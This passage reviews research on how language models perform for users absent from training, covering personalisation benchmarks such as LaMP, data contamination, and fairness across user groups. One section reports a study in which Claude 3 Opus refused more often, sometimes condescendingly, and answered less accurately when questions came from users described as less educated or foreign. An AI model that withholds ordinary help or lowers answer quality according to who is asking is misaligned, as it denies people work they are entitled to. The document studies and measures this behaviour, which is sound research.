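None of these three 2026 papers tests its method on the Amazon user split, but clustering could address one of the likely reasons for Group DRO's failure there. With ten clusters of similar reviewers, for example, each cluster would have about 24,500 training reviews, enough for a stable estimate of its loss. A new reviewer might also resemble one of the clusters.

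Clustering would not solve the problem of personal rating scales. In the earlier example of Ana and Ben, where 70% of the reviews with the same words come from people like Ana, standard training leads a model to give five stars a 70% probability. The logarithmic loss is then 0.36 for Ana and 1.20 for Ben. Group DRO would move the probability to 50%, which makes both losses 0.69. This lowers the worst loss but raises the average from 0.61 to 0.69, and the model no longer predicts which rating is more likely.

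## Does knowing a user's history help with new users?

In the tests so far, the model's only input is the text it has to judge. A deployed system often has more information, because a person who is new to the model may have been a customer for years. Suppose Ben gives four stars where Ana, writing the same words, gives five, and the model has never trained on Ben's reviews. If its input includes ten of his earlier reviews with their ratings, it may infer that he rarely gives five stars.

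The training and test users are still different people, but the model now predicts a rating $y$ from both the text $x$ and the user's history $H_u$, so it estimates $P(y \mid x, H_u)$ instead of $P(y \mid x)$. Researchers can include the history in the model's prompt (its input text) or fit a few extra parameters to it. This tests whether a method for using histories works for people other than those it was developed on.

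A user's history can improve a model's predictions without the model adapting to that user, because example reviews also give it information about the task in general. Suppose its predictions are off by 0.50 stars on average with no history, 0.42 with a stranger's history and 0.40 with the user's own. Only 0.02 of the 0.10-star improvement depends on the history being the user's own.

### The two splits of LaMP

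Many of these tests use *LaMP*, a benchmark for personalised language models (Salemi, Mysore and colleagues, 2023). One of its seven tasks is to predict a review's star rating, using reviews from the same Amazon collection as Amazon-wilds. Each example has a review, its rating and a profile of other reviews and ratings by the same person. The main score is mean absolute error in stars, so lower is better.

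LaMP offers two splits:

- The **user-based split** puts different people in the training, validation and test sets. It can show whether a method works for people on whom it was not developed.
- The **time-based split** divides each person's own data by date, as *Optimization Methods for Personalizing Large Language Models through Retrieval Augmentation* (2024) explains. It can show whether a method works on later reviews by existing users, but not whether it works for new users.

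Papers that report LaMP results may use either split. Wang, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Isolated Behaviors*, reduced the rating error from 0.498 without the user's history to 0.260 with it. They used the time-based split, so this result is not evidence about new users.

Neither split tests models on a person's first review. According to *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026), profiles in the rating task average more than 180 reviews. Like the test reviewers in Amazon-wilds, these people are new to the model but have already written many reviews.

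Salemi and colleagues trained FlanT5-base, a language model with 250 million parameters, on the rating task and varied what it could read:

| Reviews in the prompt | Error, user-based split | Error, time-based split |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0.275 | 0.280 |
| One random review by anyone | 0.286 | 0.280 |
| One random review by the same user | 0.284 | 0.279 |
| The same user's most similar review | 0.248 | 0.281 |
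| Sixteen selected reviews by the same user | 0.236 | 0.250 |

For new users, a random review of their own was no more useful than a stranger's, but their most similar review reduced the error by 10%, and sixteen reviews reduced it by 14%. These gains are modest, and the model had already learned the task from other people's reviews.

### A learned prompt that did not help new users

A company might hope to learn one general instruction for interpreting any user's history. Byrne, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users*, tested this idea with 40 training users, 30 validation users and 200 test users, all different people. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a language model whose parameters they left unchanged. Only the instruction could improve, through repeated rounds of four steps:

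1. The model follows the current instruction to write a short "persona" from up to 24 of a training user's past reviews. The persona has a summary of the user's preferences, up to six examples and up to six rules for predicting ratings.
2. With the persona in its prompt, the model predicts the ratings of other reviews by the same user.
3. The model reads a digest of its mistakes on a few users and rewrites the instruction.
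4. If the new instruction does at least as well on those users, the researchers score it on the validation users and add it to the pool of candidates.

They then took the instruction with the best validation score and applied it to one review by each test user.

| What the model could read | Error on 200 new users |
|---|---:|
| No history | 0.500 |
| A persona from another user's history | 0.565 |
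| A persona, using the starting instruction | 0.400 |
| A persona, using the learned instruction | 0.425 |
| A persona, using an instruction learned from mismatched histories | 0.425 |
| One review by the same user | 0.415 |
| Three reviews by the same user | 0.290 |
| Twenty reviews by the same user | 0.250 |

The learned instruction did slightly worse than the handwritten one it started from. Its predictions were off by 85 stars in total over the 200 reviews, against 80 for the starting instruction, and this difference could easily be chance. On a second task, sorting news articles into 15 categories, accuracy was 76.5% with the learned instruction and 77.5% with the starting one.

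Copying the user's twenty most relevant past reviews into the prompt reduced the error in predicted ratings by 0.175 stars compared with the learned instruction (95% interval 0.095 to 0.260). This is probably because the reviews show which words the person used with which rating, and a short persona loses most of that detail. However, Byrne and colleagues did not test twenty similar reviews by other people, so some of the gain may come from having examples of the task. On the news articles, copying past examples had no significant advantage.

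In the mismatched-history control, the researchers built each user's persona from a different user's history during training but still scored it on the original user's reviews. They then tested the resulting instruction with correctly matched histories. It had the same error on the rating task as the instruction trained on matched histories. If learning depended on the link between a person's history and that person's ratings, breaking the link should have produced a worse instruction.

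Byrne and colleagues compared validation scores when the model was given a user's own history and when it was given a stranger's. Using the user's own history improved the score by only 0.013 on a scale from 0 to 1, which wasn't statistically significant. They concluded that the score can't be used to tell the two kinds of history apart, so optimising for it could not teach the model to adapt.

The match between person and history may matter, but the comparison had too few users to detect it. It used 30 users with two reviews each, and its 95% interval runs from −0.029 to 0.054, or −0.12 to 0.22 stars on the rating scale. Among the 200 test users, personas from the right person's history had an error at least 0.115 stars lower than those from another user's, a difference well within this interval. The main result, that learning from 40 people did not improve on a handwritten instruction,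 still holds for this set-up.

### Are unusual users harder to serve?

Test users from the same pool as the training users will mostly resemble them. In *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore built a second test set from users with unusual profiles.

One method gives each user an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that changes how a language model behaves. Training an adapter took about 20 seconds per user. A hypernetwork, a neural network that produces the parameters of another network, generated one in 0.57 seconds. It takes a numerical summary of the user's history and outputs the whole adapter, so it needs no further training for a new user.

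To find unusual users, the researchers converted each profile into a list of numbers and grouped similar profiles into clusters. They ranked the clusters by

$$\frac{\text{average distance to the other clusters}}{1 + \text{number of users in the cluster}}$$

and took test users from the top of the ranking. A cluster of 19 users at a distance of 0.8 scores 0.04, while one of 199 users at a distance of 1.0 scores only 0.005. The ranking thus favours small clusters, even when a larger one is somewhat further away. For comparison, they also drew a random test set that reflected the mix of clusters in the whole population.

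The table compares the hypernetwork with the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, without an adapter or a history. The rating task has 200 users in each test set.

| Task | Random users, no history | Random users, hypernetwork | Outlying users, no history | Outlying users, hypernetwork |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Product ratings (error) | 0.452 | 0.383 | 0.465 | 0.258 |
| Movie tags (accuracy) | 34.5% | 44.2% | 44.9% | 54.3% |
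| News categories (accuracy) | 65.3% | 71.6% | 57.9% | 62.4% |
| Citations (accuracy) | 51.9% | 58.3% | 56.8% | 57.6% |

Outlying users were sometimes easier to predict. For movie tags, both models were about 10 points more accurate on them. For news categories, the hypernetwork was 9.2 points less accurate on outlying users, but the model without a history also lost 7.4 points. Most of the hypernetwork's drop therefore seems to come from harder articles or users rather than a failure to adapt, although each of these test sets had only 32 users. Adaptation most clearly worked less well for citations, where the hypernetwork's advantage over the model without a history shrank from 6.4 points to 0.8.

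On product ratings, the hypernetwork's error was 0.125 stars lower for outlying users than for random ones. An approximate 95% interval for the difference is 0.02 to 0.23, so chance probably doesn't explain all of it. Two other methods that use the full history, one that reads it and one that trains an adapter on it, also had lower errors on the outlying users, but the model without a history did not. Perhaps some of the small clusters contain people with unusual but consistent habits, such as giving five stars to everything, which a model can easily learn from their history.

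Tan and colleagues also replaced the profiles of the outlying users. The rating error rose from 0.258 to 0.276 with random profiles and to 0.322 with shuffled ones. The model without a history had an error of 0.465, so at least two-thirds of the improvement did not depend on having the right profile.

### How much does a history add to training on other people?

A fairer comparison starts with a model that has already learned the task from other people. Sui, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?*, trained Llama-2-7B, an older language model, on each task and then tested several ways of using new users' histories. On product ratings, this training cut the error from 1.342 to 0.221 without any personal history.

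| Method, after training on other people's reviews | Error on new users |
|---|---:|
| No history | 0.221 |
| Past reviews in the prompt | 0.216 |
| Hypernetwork | 0.215 |
| A separate adapter for each user | 0.181 |
| LINEUP | 0.152 |

Adding past reviews to the prompt now made almost no difference, and the same was true of the hypernetwork. The methods that fitted parameters to each new user's history did better. Sui and colleagues' LINEUP uses the user's history and the current review to select and weight four components from a shared bank of 32. It then fits eight numbers to the user's history, whereas the separate adapters have 4.19 million parameters each.

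LINEUP's error was 31% lower than that of the model without a history, so a user's history can still help after a model has been thoroughly trained on other people. The exact ranking of methods is less certain because most tasks in the study had about 100 test users, and a difference of 0.02 could come from a few reviews.

The study also tested new users with limited histories, except on the product ratings. For news categories, accuracy was 78.3% without a history, 80.6% with one past example and 82.2% with the full history. The first example accounted for more than half of the improvement, so even people who have just signed up may benefit, although an example from a different user might have produced some of the same gain.

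### A test on 1,000 new users

Most tests of personalisation use few people because running a large model on long histories is expensive. Park (2026) trained a method called *MoF* on 100 users and tested it on 1,000 others. MoF works with language models whose parameters are not public, in this case OpenAI's GPT-3.5. A small model selects useful items from the user's history, GPT-3.5 reads them and proposes several answers, and another small model scores the answers and picks one. Both small models combine several shared scoring components, weighted according to the user's history.

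| Method | Product ratings (error) | Movie tags (accuracy) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No history | 0.515 | 39.1% |
| One past item in the prompt | 0.676 | 40.9% |
| Two past items | 0.521 | 48.0% |
| Four past items | 0.449 | 50.8% |
| MoF | 0.354 | 57.7% |

MoF had the best result on both tasks without further training on the new users. With 1,000 people, its lead of almost 0.1 stars over using four past reviews is unlikely to be chance. But Park trained MoF on 100 people's data, while the other methods in this table had no such training. So part of its lead may come from learning the task rather than from using each person's history better.

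GPT-3.5 predicted users' ratings less accurately when given one past review than when given none. It may give that review too much weight, for instance by copying its rating. A method that works well with long histories could therefore make predictions worse for users with only one review. The effect depends on the model, since one review reduced the error in the experiment by Byrne and colleagues.

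MoF scores answers with a kind of reward model, which estimates how much a person would like a response. Park also tested this model alone on three samples of 50 new users, without the part of MoF that selects history items for the prompt. Without further training on those users, it reduced the rating error from 0.500 to 0.347 but raised movie-tag accuracy only from 42.0% to 44.0%. If each user had one test item, the accuracy gain is three more correct answers out of 150.

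In these tasks, the only correct answer for each example is the rating or tag that the person gave. But when a user chooses between two chatbot replies, both may be correct and the user may prefer one. A reward model that selects the right star rating for new users may not predict which reply they prefer.

### Do the worst-served users benefit?

The main results of all these studies are averages, and an average can improve while some people get worse predictions. Suppose adding user histories removes one-star errors for 20 of 100 users and introduces them for 10 others. The average error falls by 0.10 stars, the same as if the histories had helped 10 users and harmed none.

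The LaMP results show a sign of this problem. When Salemi and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the histories of new users, its mean absolute error on ratings fell from 0.706 to 0.620. But its root mean square error, which gives large mistakes more weight, rose from 0.972 to 1.049, so large mistakes contributed more to the total.

We can't tell from the rating task who receives those large mistakes, because it has about one test review per person. In Tan and colleagues' study, for example, 200 random users supplied 221 test reviews. Byrne and colleagues found that the personas from all three of their instructions led to a wrong rating for 47 of the 200 test users. Some of these users may be consistently hard to predict, while others may have written one misleading review.

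Some studies break down their results by the amount of user history. Tan and colleagues compare users with long and short histories, and Sui and colleagues vary how much history the model can use. But a model can still perform badly for a user with a long history, so neither comparison replaces a score for each user.

Researchers could use LaMP's source data to calculate 10th-percentile accuracy, as Koh and colleagues did for Amazon-wilds. From a profile of 180 reviews, they could set aside 75 for testing and leave 105 as the history. They could then compare the same users' scores with no history, their own history and another user's history.

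Amazon-wilds could also be used to test whether a user's history helps, because its test reviewers have many further reviews. Training DistilBERT on those reviews with their true ratings did little to raise the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. However, the model's input didn't identify each review's author, so it could learn a reviewer's rating habits only if it recognised their writing. A model that reads a reviewer's past ratings alongside each new review might improve accuracy for that reviewer much more.

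## Do user splits still test models trained on the web?

Researchers who build a user split control only their own training data. A large language model has already learned from a vast collection of web text during pretraining, and many developers do not disclose what that collection contains. Amazon reviews and comments on news sites are public, so a model may already have been trained on text by the "unseen" test users. When a model's training data include test data, or data closely tied to them, researchers call it contamination.

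### What the model may have read

A model's web training data may include other reviews by the test users. If so, those users are not truly unseen, and the gap between the model's scores on familiar and unseen users should shrink. The effect may be small, since DistilBERT gained only about 2 points when Sagawa and colleagues trained it on rated reviews by the test users. It could be greater today, because larger models may be better at linking a review to its author and that author's other ratings.

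A model's training data may also include the test texts without their labels. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), a study of the web collection C4, distinguishes this from contamination by texts and labels together. The Civil Comments appeared on news pages without toxicity labels, which crowdworkers added later. Training on those pages would make the wording familiar without revealing the labels, so it should raise scores only a little. Amazon shows the star rating beside the review, so a model trained on a test review from the site has probably been trained on its rating too.

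The most serious case is a model trained on the dataset itself, including its texts and labels. A high score may then reflect memorisation, and such a test set is unsuitable for measuring performance, according to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. Licences give limited protection, because websites host copies of datasets even when the licences forbid it (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023, *Time Travel in LLMs*). *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) explains that contamination can also happen after pretraining, when developers fine-tune a model or improve it after release.

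Memorised answers distort comparisons between users as well as the average. Suppose a model would have accuracy $a$ on a reviewer without contamination, and has memorised the answers to a share $m$ of that person's test reviews, regardless of their difficulty. Its measured accuracy is then

$$m + (1-m)\,a.$$

DistilBERT's average accuracy on unseen Amazon reviewers is 71.9%, and its 10th-percentile accuracy is 53.8%. If $m$ is 10% for everyone, these rise to 74.7% and 58.4%, and the gap between them falls from 18.1 to 16.3 points. If $m$ is 50%, the gap falls to 9 points. Contamination could therefore look like progress for the worst-served users. It could also widen the gap if the model has memorised more reviews by the people it already predicts well.

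### Evidence of contamination

Nobody seems to have published a test for contamination of Amazon-wilds or CivilComments-wilds. The closest evidence comes from other collections of reviews. Golchin and Surdeanu gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the names of a dataset and split, along with an item's label and beginning, and asked for the rest word for word. They counted a split as contaminated if a model reproduced at least one of ten items exactly or two almost exactly. To check the method, they trained GPT-3.5 on parts of three datasets, and it then reproduced at least one item from each.

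By this test, GPT-4 had seen the training set of a collection of IMDB film reviews but showed no sign of having seen the test set. Neither model showed signs of having seen a set of Yelp reviews. Ten items are too few to rule out contamination, though. If a model can reproduce 5% of a split, a sample of ten will contain none of those items 60% of the time. The difference between the two IMDB sets could also be chance, since a single match is enough to count a split as contaminated. The method could also easily miss contamination by a test user's other reviews, because a model can learn that a reviewer is generous without being able to reproduce any of that person's reviews.

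In *Do LLMs Memorize Recommendation Datasets?*, Di Palma, Merra and colleagues (2025) tested whether nine models had memorised records from MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 people. They showed the models a few records and asked them to complete others. The table gives the share that each of five models completed correctly. A user record consists of gender, age group, occupation and postcode, and a viewing record is the next film in a user's list.

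| Model | Film titles | User records | Viewing records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 80.8% | 16.5% | 9.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.5% | 13.3% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 15.1% | 15.3% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 3.7% | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 1.9% | 11.0% | 6.5% |

Later work casts doubt on the last two columns. Colacicco, Guida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data*, automatically searched for better prompts for two small Llama models. The 1B model's score on film titles rose to 18.1%, but both models recovered fewer than 0.1% of user and rating records. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) gave three open models all but the last item in each user's history and asked for the missing one. The models named it correctly for 0.03% to 0.22% of MovieLens users, and the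 study detected no memorisation in datasets about books and beauty products.

The prompts and models differ between these studies, so they don't contradict each other directly. But it is odd that a model with one billion parameters recalls almost as many user records as one with 405 billion, when the larger model recalls nearly eight times as many film titles. There is good evidence that language models have memorised film titles from this dataset, but weak evidence that they have memorised individual users.

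Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, measured how leaked user data affects scores. They trained a copy of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, on a random 10% of MovieLens-1M, then built the same recommendation systems on the original and the copy. They scored each system by how well it ranked films for each user, averaged over users, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

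| System | Built on the original model | Built on the contaminated copy |
|---|---:|---:|
| TALLRec | 0.675 | 0.847 |
| CoLLM-MF | 0.678 | 0.772 |
| BinLLM | 0.691 | 0.792 |

The leak turned the weakest of the three systems into the strongest. The leaked sample came from the whole dataset, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading test records from that of reading other records by the same people.

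Leaks did not always improve performance. When the researchers mixed the 10% sample with six times as much data from unrelated datasets, four of seven systems improved and three got worse. On a dataset of Amazon book ratings, the effects of the same mixture ranged from −29% to +11%. So a contaminated model's score is not necessarily too high, and subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it. These results are averages over users, so they don't show how leaks affected the worst-served users.

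### What "out-of-distribution" can still mean

When Koh and colleagues tested DistilBERT, an unseen reviewer was someone with no reviews in the benchmark's training set. If researchers fine-tune a web-trained model on that set today, the scores still show whether the fine-tuning carries over to reviewers outside it, but not whether the model was already trained on those reviewers' writing from the web.

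Many researchers now test a language model by giving it instructions and a review, without any fine-tuning, so the benchmark's training set plays no part. The "familiar" and "unseen" Amazon reviewers were drawn at random from the same pool, so the model should do equally well on both, apart from chance. A clearly higher score on one group would suggest contamination, for example if the model's pretraining data included the benchmark's training file but not its test file. Equal scores would not rule out contamination, because the pretraining data could include both files.

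Without a list of a model's training data, researchers can choose test data by date. *A Strategy to Combine 1stGen Transformers and Open LLMs* (2024) describes two sets of film reviews collected between August 2023 and May 2024, after the release of the models being tested. This rules out contamination by the test reviews, provided they were also written after the models' training ended. But someone who reviewed a film in 2024 may have been posting since 2010, and the models may have trained on those earlier posts. A user split for a web-trained model would need people whose first public text came after the training data ended, and it couldn't be reused for a new model trained on later text. The Amazon Reviews 2023 collection ends in September 2023, so it can't supply new users for a model trained on more recent web data.

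On the Amazon reviews, the gap between average and 10th-percentile accuracy across reviewers hardly depends on whether those reviewers appeared in the training data, so it is still worth measuring when the training data are unknown. Even in a contaminated model, a large gap would show that the model serves some people much worse than others.

### Language models on reviews and comments

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to report both an average and a tail score for a generative language model on either WILDS text dataset. The recent results come from models that turn text into numbers for a classifier. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned a newer model of this kind on Amazon-wilds, and it scored almost the same as DistilBERT when given one review at a time. Its average and 10th percentile both rose when it was also given 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings.

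On CivilComments-wilds, *UNMASK* reports worst-group accuracies of 59.0% for BERT and 55.7% for RoBERTa after standard training, compared with 56.0% for DistilBERT in 2021. The last-layer method DFR raised BERT and RoBERTa to about 72%, using groups based on words and other features that might mislead the model. The results mainly show that the benchmark is still difficult for older models like these.

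*Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) uses earlier test results for 56 generative models on 2,000 of the Civil Comments, half of which mention Black people and half White people. Each model had to say whether a comment was toxic. The study gives each model's accuracy and, as a measure of fairness, the difference between the shares of the two groups of comments that it labelled toxic. OPT-66B had a difference of only 0.2 points, but it probably labelled almost every comment toxic, since its accuracy was 29.5% and 29.4% of the comments were toxic. AI21's J2-Large was 59.7% accurate with a difference of 7.4 points. Labelling every comment harmless would have given an accuracy of 70.6% and no difference.

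The accuracy of newer language models also varies between groups on other toxicity datasets. In *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025), accuracy ranged from 41% to 100% depending on the model and the group the text was about. Because there were many groups, the lowest figure partly reflects chance. The most accurate model overall was a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, at 79%, and step-by-step reasoning helped the language models very little. About 40% of the test texts came from GPT-3, an earlier language model, and accuracy was 20% higher on these than on texts by people. A benchmark with many machine-written examples may therefore make toxicity detection look easier than it is.

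*ModelCitizens* compares a small Llama model, fine-tuned on the dataset's own labels, with larger general-purpose models. The small model was on average 5.5 points more accurate than the best of them. But Gemini 2.0 Flash and o4-mini outperformed it on content about Black and Latino people, so choosing the model with the highest average accuracy would have given worse results for these two groups.

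*Do Reviews Matter for Recommendations in the Era of Large Language Models?* (2025) tested star-rating prediction on Amazon data in which each user and product has at least five reviews, a much lower minimum than in Amazon-wilds. Fine-tuned language models had the lowest mean absolute error, but older neural networks often had a lower mean squared error, so the language models probably made more large errors. The study's averages don't show whether these errors were concentrated among the same users.

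### Predicting behaviour as a test of generalisation

In *User Behavior Prediction as a Generic, Robust, Scalable, and Low-Cost Evaluation Strategy*, Saha and Choudhury (2025) propose measuring generalisation by asking a model to predict what particular people will do. This is meant to address contamination without keeping test data secret.

They argue that web text records what people did in particular situations, so a model that learns to predict it learns to predict behaviour. They consider mathematics problems the weakest test of generalisation because the answers are the same for everyone. Questions whose answers depend on a person's culture or group are a stronger test, and those whose answers depend on the individual are the strongest. They also argue that memorisation won't help much, because people's preferences change, and that the test takes few resources because researchers can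 reuse existing recommendation data.

Their measure compares a group's actual choices with a model's predictions. If $p_i$ is the share of the group's choices that go to item $i$, and $q_i$ is the model's prediction of that share, then

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i \qquad\qquad \hat{H} = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i.$$

The entropy $H$ measures how varied the group's choices are. The cross-entropy $\hat{H}$ equals $H$ if the model's predictions are perfect and is higher otherwise. Suppose a large group divides equally between two films. Its entropy is 1 bit, and a model that predicts equal shares matches this with a cross-entropy of 1 bit. Three friends within the group always choose the first film, so their entropy is 0. If the model still predicts equal shares for them, its cross-entropy stays at 1 bit. A model that has learned only general preferences will therefore fail as groups become smaller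 and more distinctive. Saha and Choudhury look for the point where this happens.

They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MovieLens-1M and on listening records from last.fm, a music site, with about 5,000 prompts for each. A prompt described someone by age, gender, occupation or location, by up to 20 films or songs from their history, or by both. The model had to choose and rank 10 items from a list of 50, half of which were items that nobody in the matching group had chosen.

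GPT-4o did slightly better than GPT-4o mini, and both did much better than Llama, which was only a little better than random choice on films. All three got worse as the groups became more specific. They did best with demographic descriptions alone, followed by descriptions and histories together, then histories alone. Results for music were worse throughout.

The results fit the proposal's predictions, but the experiment doesn't avoid contamination. The models have to predict records in MovieLens-1M, which stay the same even though people's tastes may change. Di Palma and colleagues tested all three models for memorisation of the same dataset. GPT-4o recalled the most film titles, followed by GPT-4o mini and then Llama, which is also their order in the prediction test. A more capable model might well do better at both, so the match doesn't prove that memory produced the results. A fairer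 test would use choices that people made after the model's training ended.

The experiment also doesn't test predictions about individuals. Each prompt describes one person, but the correct answer is the combined behaviour of everyone who fits the description, and the researchers excluded groups with fewer than three people when they used histories. In a group of three, the share who chose a film can only be 0, a third, two thirds or 1, so the "true" preferences are very imprecise. This noise could explain some of the apparent failure on small groups.

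Saha and Choudhury also used the group's actual probabilities in the formula, not the models'. They assigned the ten highest to the model's ten choices in order and arranged the other 40 items in the best possible way. A model that ranks the right ten films in the right order gets a perfect score even if it can't predict how strongly the group prefers the first to the tenth. The researchers call the resulting estimate optimistic.

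*LLMs, Virtual Users, and Bias* (2025) does test predictions about individuals. Language models predicted 384 people's answers to 30 yes-or-no survey questions, and the best two, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 71% of the time. A random forest, a much simpler model, was right 71.6% of the time after training on 1% of the survey data, none of it from the 384 people, and 74.9% after training on 95%. On this survey, a small amount of data from other respondents was therefore about as useful as what the language models had learned from the web.

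### The same question from different users

Another way to compare users is to keep the question fixed and change only the information the model has about the person asking. If the model has memorised the answer, it has memorised it for every user, so contamination alone can't explain a difference between users. The question's intrinsic difficulty is also the same for everyone.

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 1,000 science questions from SciQ and 817 questions about common misconceptions from TruthfulQA. They placed a short self-description before each multiple-choice question and compared the models' answers with their answers to the question alone.

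One experiment used invented pairs of people from the United States and Iran who differed in education but had the same hobbies and wrote similarly. The table gives accuracy on the science questions.

| Model | No description | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 96.2% | 95.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6% | 94.1% | 94.8% | 91.7% | 69.3% |
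| Llama 3 8B | 88.7% | 67.4% | 77.0% | 74.3% | 66.0% |

Claude's accuracy fell by 26 points for the less educated Iranian but by less than 1 point for the more educated one. On TruthfulQA, it fell by 12 points and 1 point respectively. GPT-4 showed no significant differences in this experiment. Llama did worse on the science questions with every description, including that of the educated American, which suggests that much of its loss came from the extra text in the prompt. Comparing two descriptions is therefore fairer than comparing a description with none.

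Some of Claude's lower accuracy came from refusals, which don't count as correct answers. Across both datasets, it refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions without a user description. For example, it declined to tell a man from a Russian village which type of bomb releases an especially large share of its energy as heat, but answered "nuclear" when asked without the description. Of the refusals to less educated users that the researchers read, 43.7% contained condescending or mocking language.

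A separate experiment varied English proficiency. On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for people who wrote as non-native speakers, and accuracy fell most for those who also had little education. The user descriptions change the language and the stated facts at the same time. One man writes that he comes from "small village in Russia" and that his English is "not fancy". A less educated Texan writes in dialect about his lack of "schoolin'". In both cases the question is in standard English, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model understands questions in dialect.

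The researchers invented all these descriptions, mostly with the help of a language model, and acknowledge that the descriptions may exaggerate stereotypes. For highly educated users, they also adapted real biographies of PhD students, changing the names, countries and universities but keeping the grammar and any typing errors. With these biographies, Claude's accuracy on the science questions was 92.9% for an Iranian man, 91.3% for an Iranian woman, and between 95.0% and 95.7% for the American and Chinese students. The accuracy of GPT-4 and Llama barely differed by country. Country alone can therefore change accuracy by a few points with realistic text, but the much larger effect of low education was measured only with invented users.

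Another weakness is the small number of descriptions. With 1,000 questions, a 26-point fall can't be chance, but it shows only that one particular description lowered Claude's accuracy. When the researchers wrote two other descriptions of less educated Iranians, one of a man and one of a woman, Claude scored about 80% with each, 11 points higher than in the table. Variation between people matters here, as it does among Amazon reviewers, and one to three descriptions per group are too few to measure it. A stronger experiment would use dozens of descriptions for each group, based on text by real users, and report the spread within each group as well as the average. It would also need current models, since the three tested here date from 2024 or earlier.

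## Which users do present benchmarks leave out?

Amazon-wilds identifies who wrote each review but doesn't record the reviewer's traits. CivilComments-wilds labels the groups mentioned in a comment, but not who wrote it. Researchers therefore can't use either dataset to test whether a model works less well for, say, older reviewers or Black commenters.

To show this, a benchmark needs author identifiers, some traits of those authors and a split that keeps test authors out of the training data. At least two text sources, the Stack Exchange posts described earlier and PRISM, have all three. PRISM is a collection of chatbot conversations that several research teams have split by user. Most other candidates lack at least one of the three.

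### Traits inferred from text or photographs

Many fairness studies use tweets in African American English and Standard American English. *Fair Text Classification via Transferable Representations* (2025) describes a common version in which a model classifies tweets as positive or negative, with 100,000 tweets for training and 8,000 each for validation and testing. The tweet's dialect is used as a proxy for the author's ethnicity, and for race in *Selecting Shots for Demographic Fairness in Few-Shot Learning with Large Language Models* (2023). A Black author who writes in Standard American English therefore counts as white. The test can show that a model handles a dialect badly, but not how well it works for Black authors in general.

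*The Authors Matter* (2021) uses tweets labelled by hand with their authors' age and gender, but it has only two age groups, 18 to 34 and 35 or over. A model could fail on tweets by people in their seventies without much effect on the older group's score.

Inferring a trait from the text also makes the comparison partly circular, since the words that put an author in a group may also cause the model's mistakes. Huang, Xing and colleagues (2020), in *Multilingual Twitter Corpus and Baselines for Evaluating Demographic Bias in Hate Speech*, used authors' profiles instead. They combined hate-speech datasets in five languages, used a face-analysis program to estimate age, gender and race from profile photos, and took each author's country from the stated location. Crowdworkers then judged the photos of 50 users per language.

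| Language | Users | Tweets | Tweets per user | Program agreed with crowdworkers on race | Agreed on age group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 64,067 | 83,077 | 1.3 | 90% | 86% |
| Italian | 3,810 | 5,671 | 1.5 | 96% | 82% |
| Polish | 86 | 10,919 | 127 | 96% | 88% |
| Portuguese | 600 | 1,852 | 3.1 | 78% | 82% |
| Spanish | 4,600 | 4,831 | 1.1 | 82% | 76% |

These percentages measure agreement about users' appearance, and people who agree can still be wrong about the person. The percentages are also imprecise. With 50 users, the 95% interval for the Portuguese figure of 78% runs from 65% to 87%.

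Huang and colleagues split the tweets at random. Most English authors have only one tweet, so most English test authors are new to the model, but nearly every Polish test author must also appear in the training data. The team withheld user identifiers from the public release to protect privacy, so other researchers cannot use it to split the tweets by user.

Errors in inferred traits usually make the accuracy gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a model is 60% accurate on a group that makes up 5% of users and 80% accurate on everyone else. A program that correctly classifies 90% of the users in the group and 90% of those outside it will put 14% of users in the group, but only about a third of them will belong there. The group's measured accuracy is then about 74%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to 6. This assumes that the program's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.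 If they are related, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Huang and colleagues argue that a difference between inferred groups still shows bias along some grouping, even if the groups don't quite match their names. That is a fair defence when researchers find a large gap, but finding no gap is weak evidence that a model treats the real groups equally.

### Student essays

Essay collections often have better information about their writers. ASAP 2.0 has about 24,000 student essays and records each student's gender, race or ethnicity, disability, economic disadvantage and whether they are learning English, according to *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring* (2026). PERSUADE 2.0 has more than 25,000 essays by US students in grades 6 to 12. *A large-scale corpus for assessing written argumentation*, which introduces PERSUADE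 2.0, describes demographic information for each writer, but *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that some of the 15 topics lack it.

Holding out a whole collection of essays is one way to test on new writers. *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) does this with ELLIPSE, which has 6,483 essays by English learners in US schools and records their race or ethnicity and income background. The essay questions are also different, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to the writers alone.

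The scores may also be biased. If human raters mark one group's essays too harshly, a model that reproduces their scores will look accurate for that group. Koh and colleagues mention rater bias in essay scoring. They also cite student privacy and the secrecy of commercial tests as reasons education has few standard datasets.

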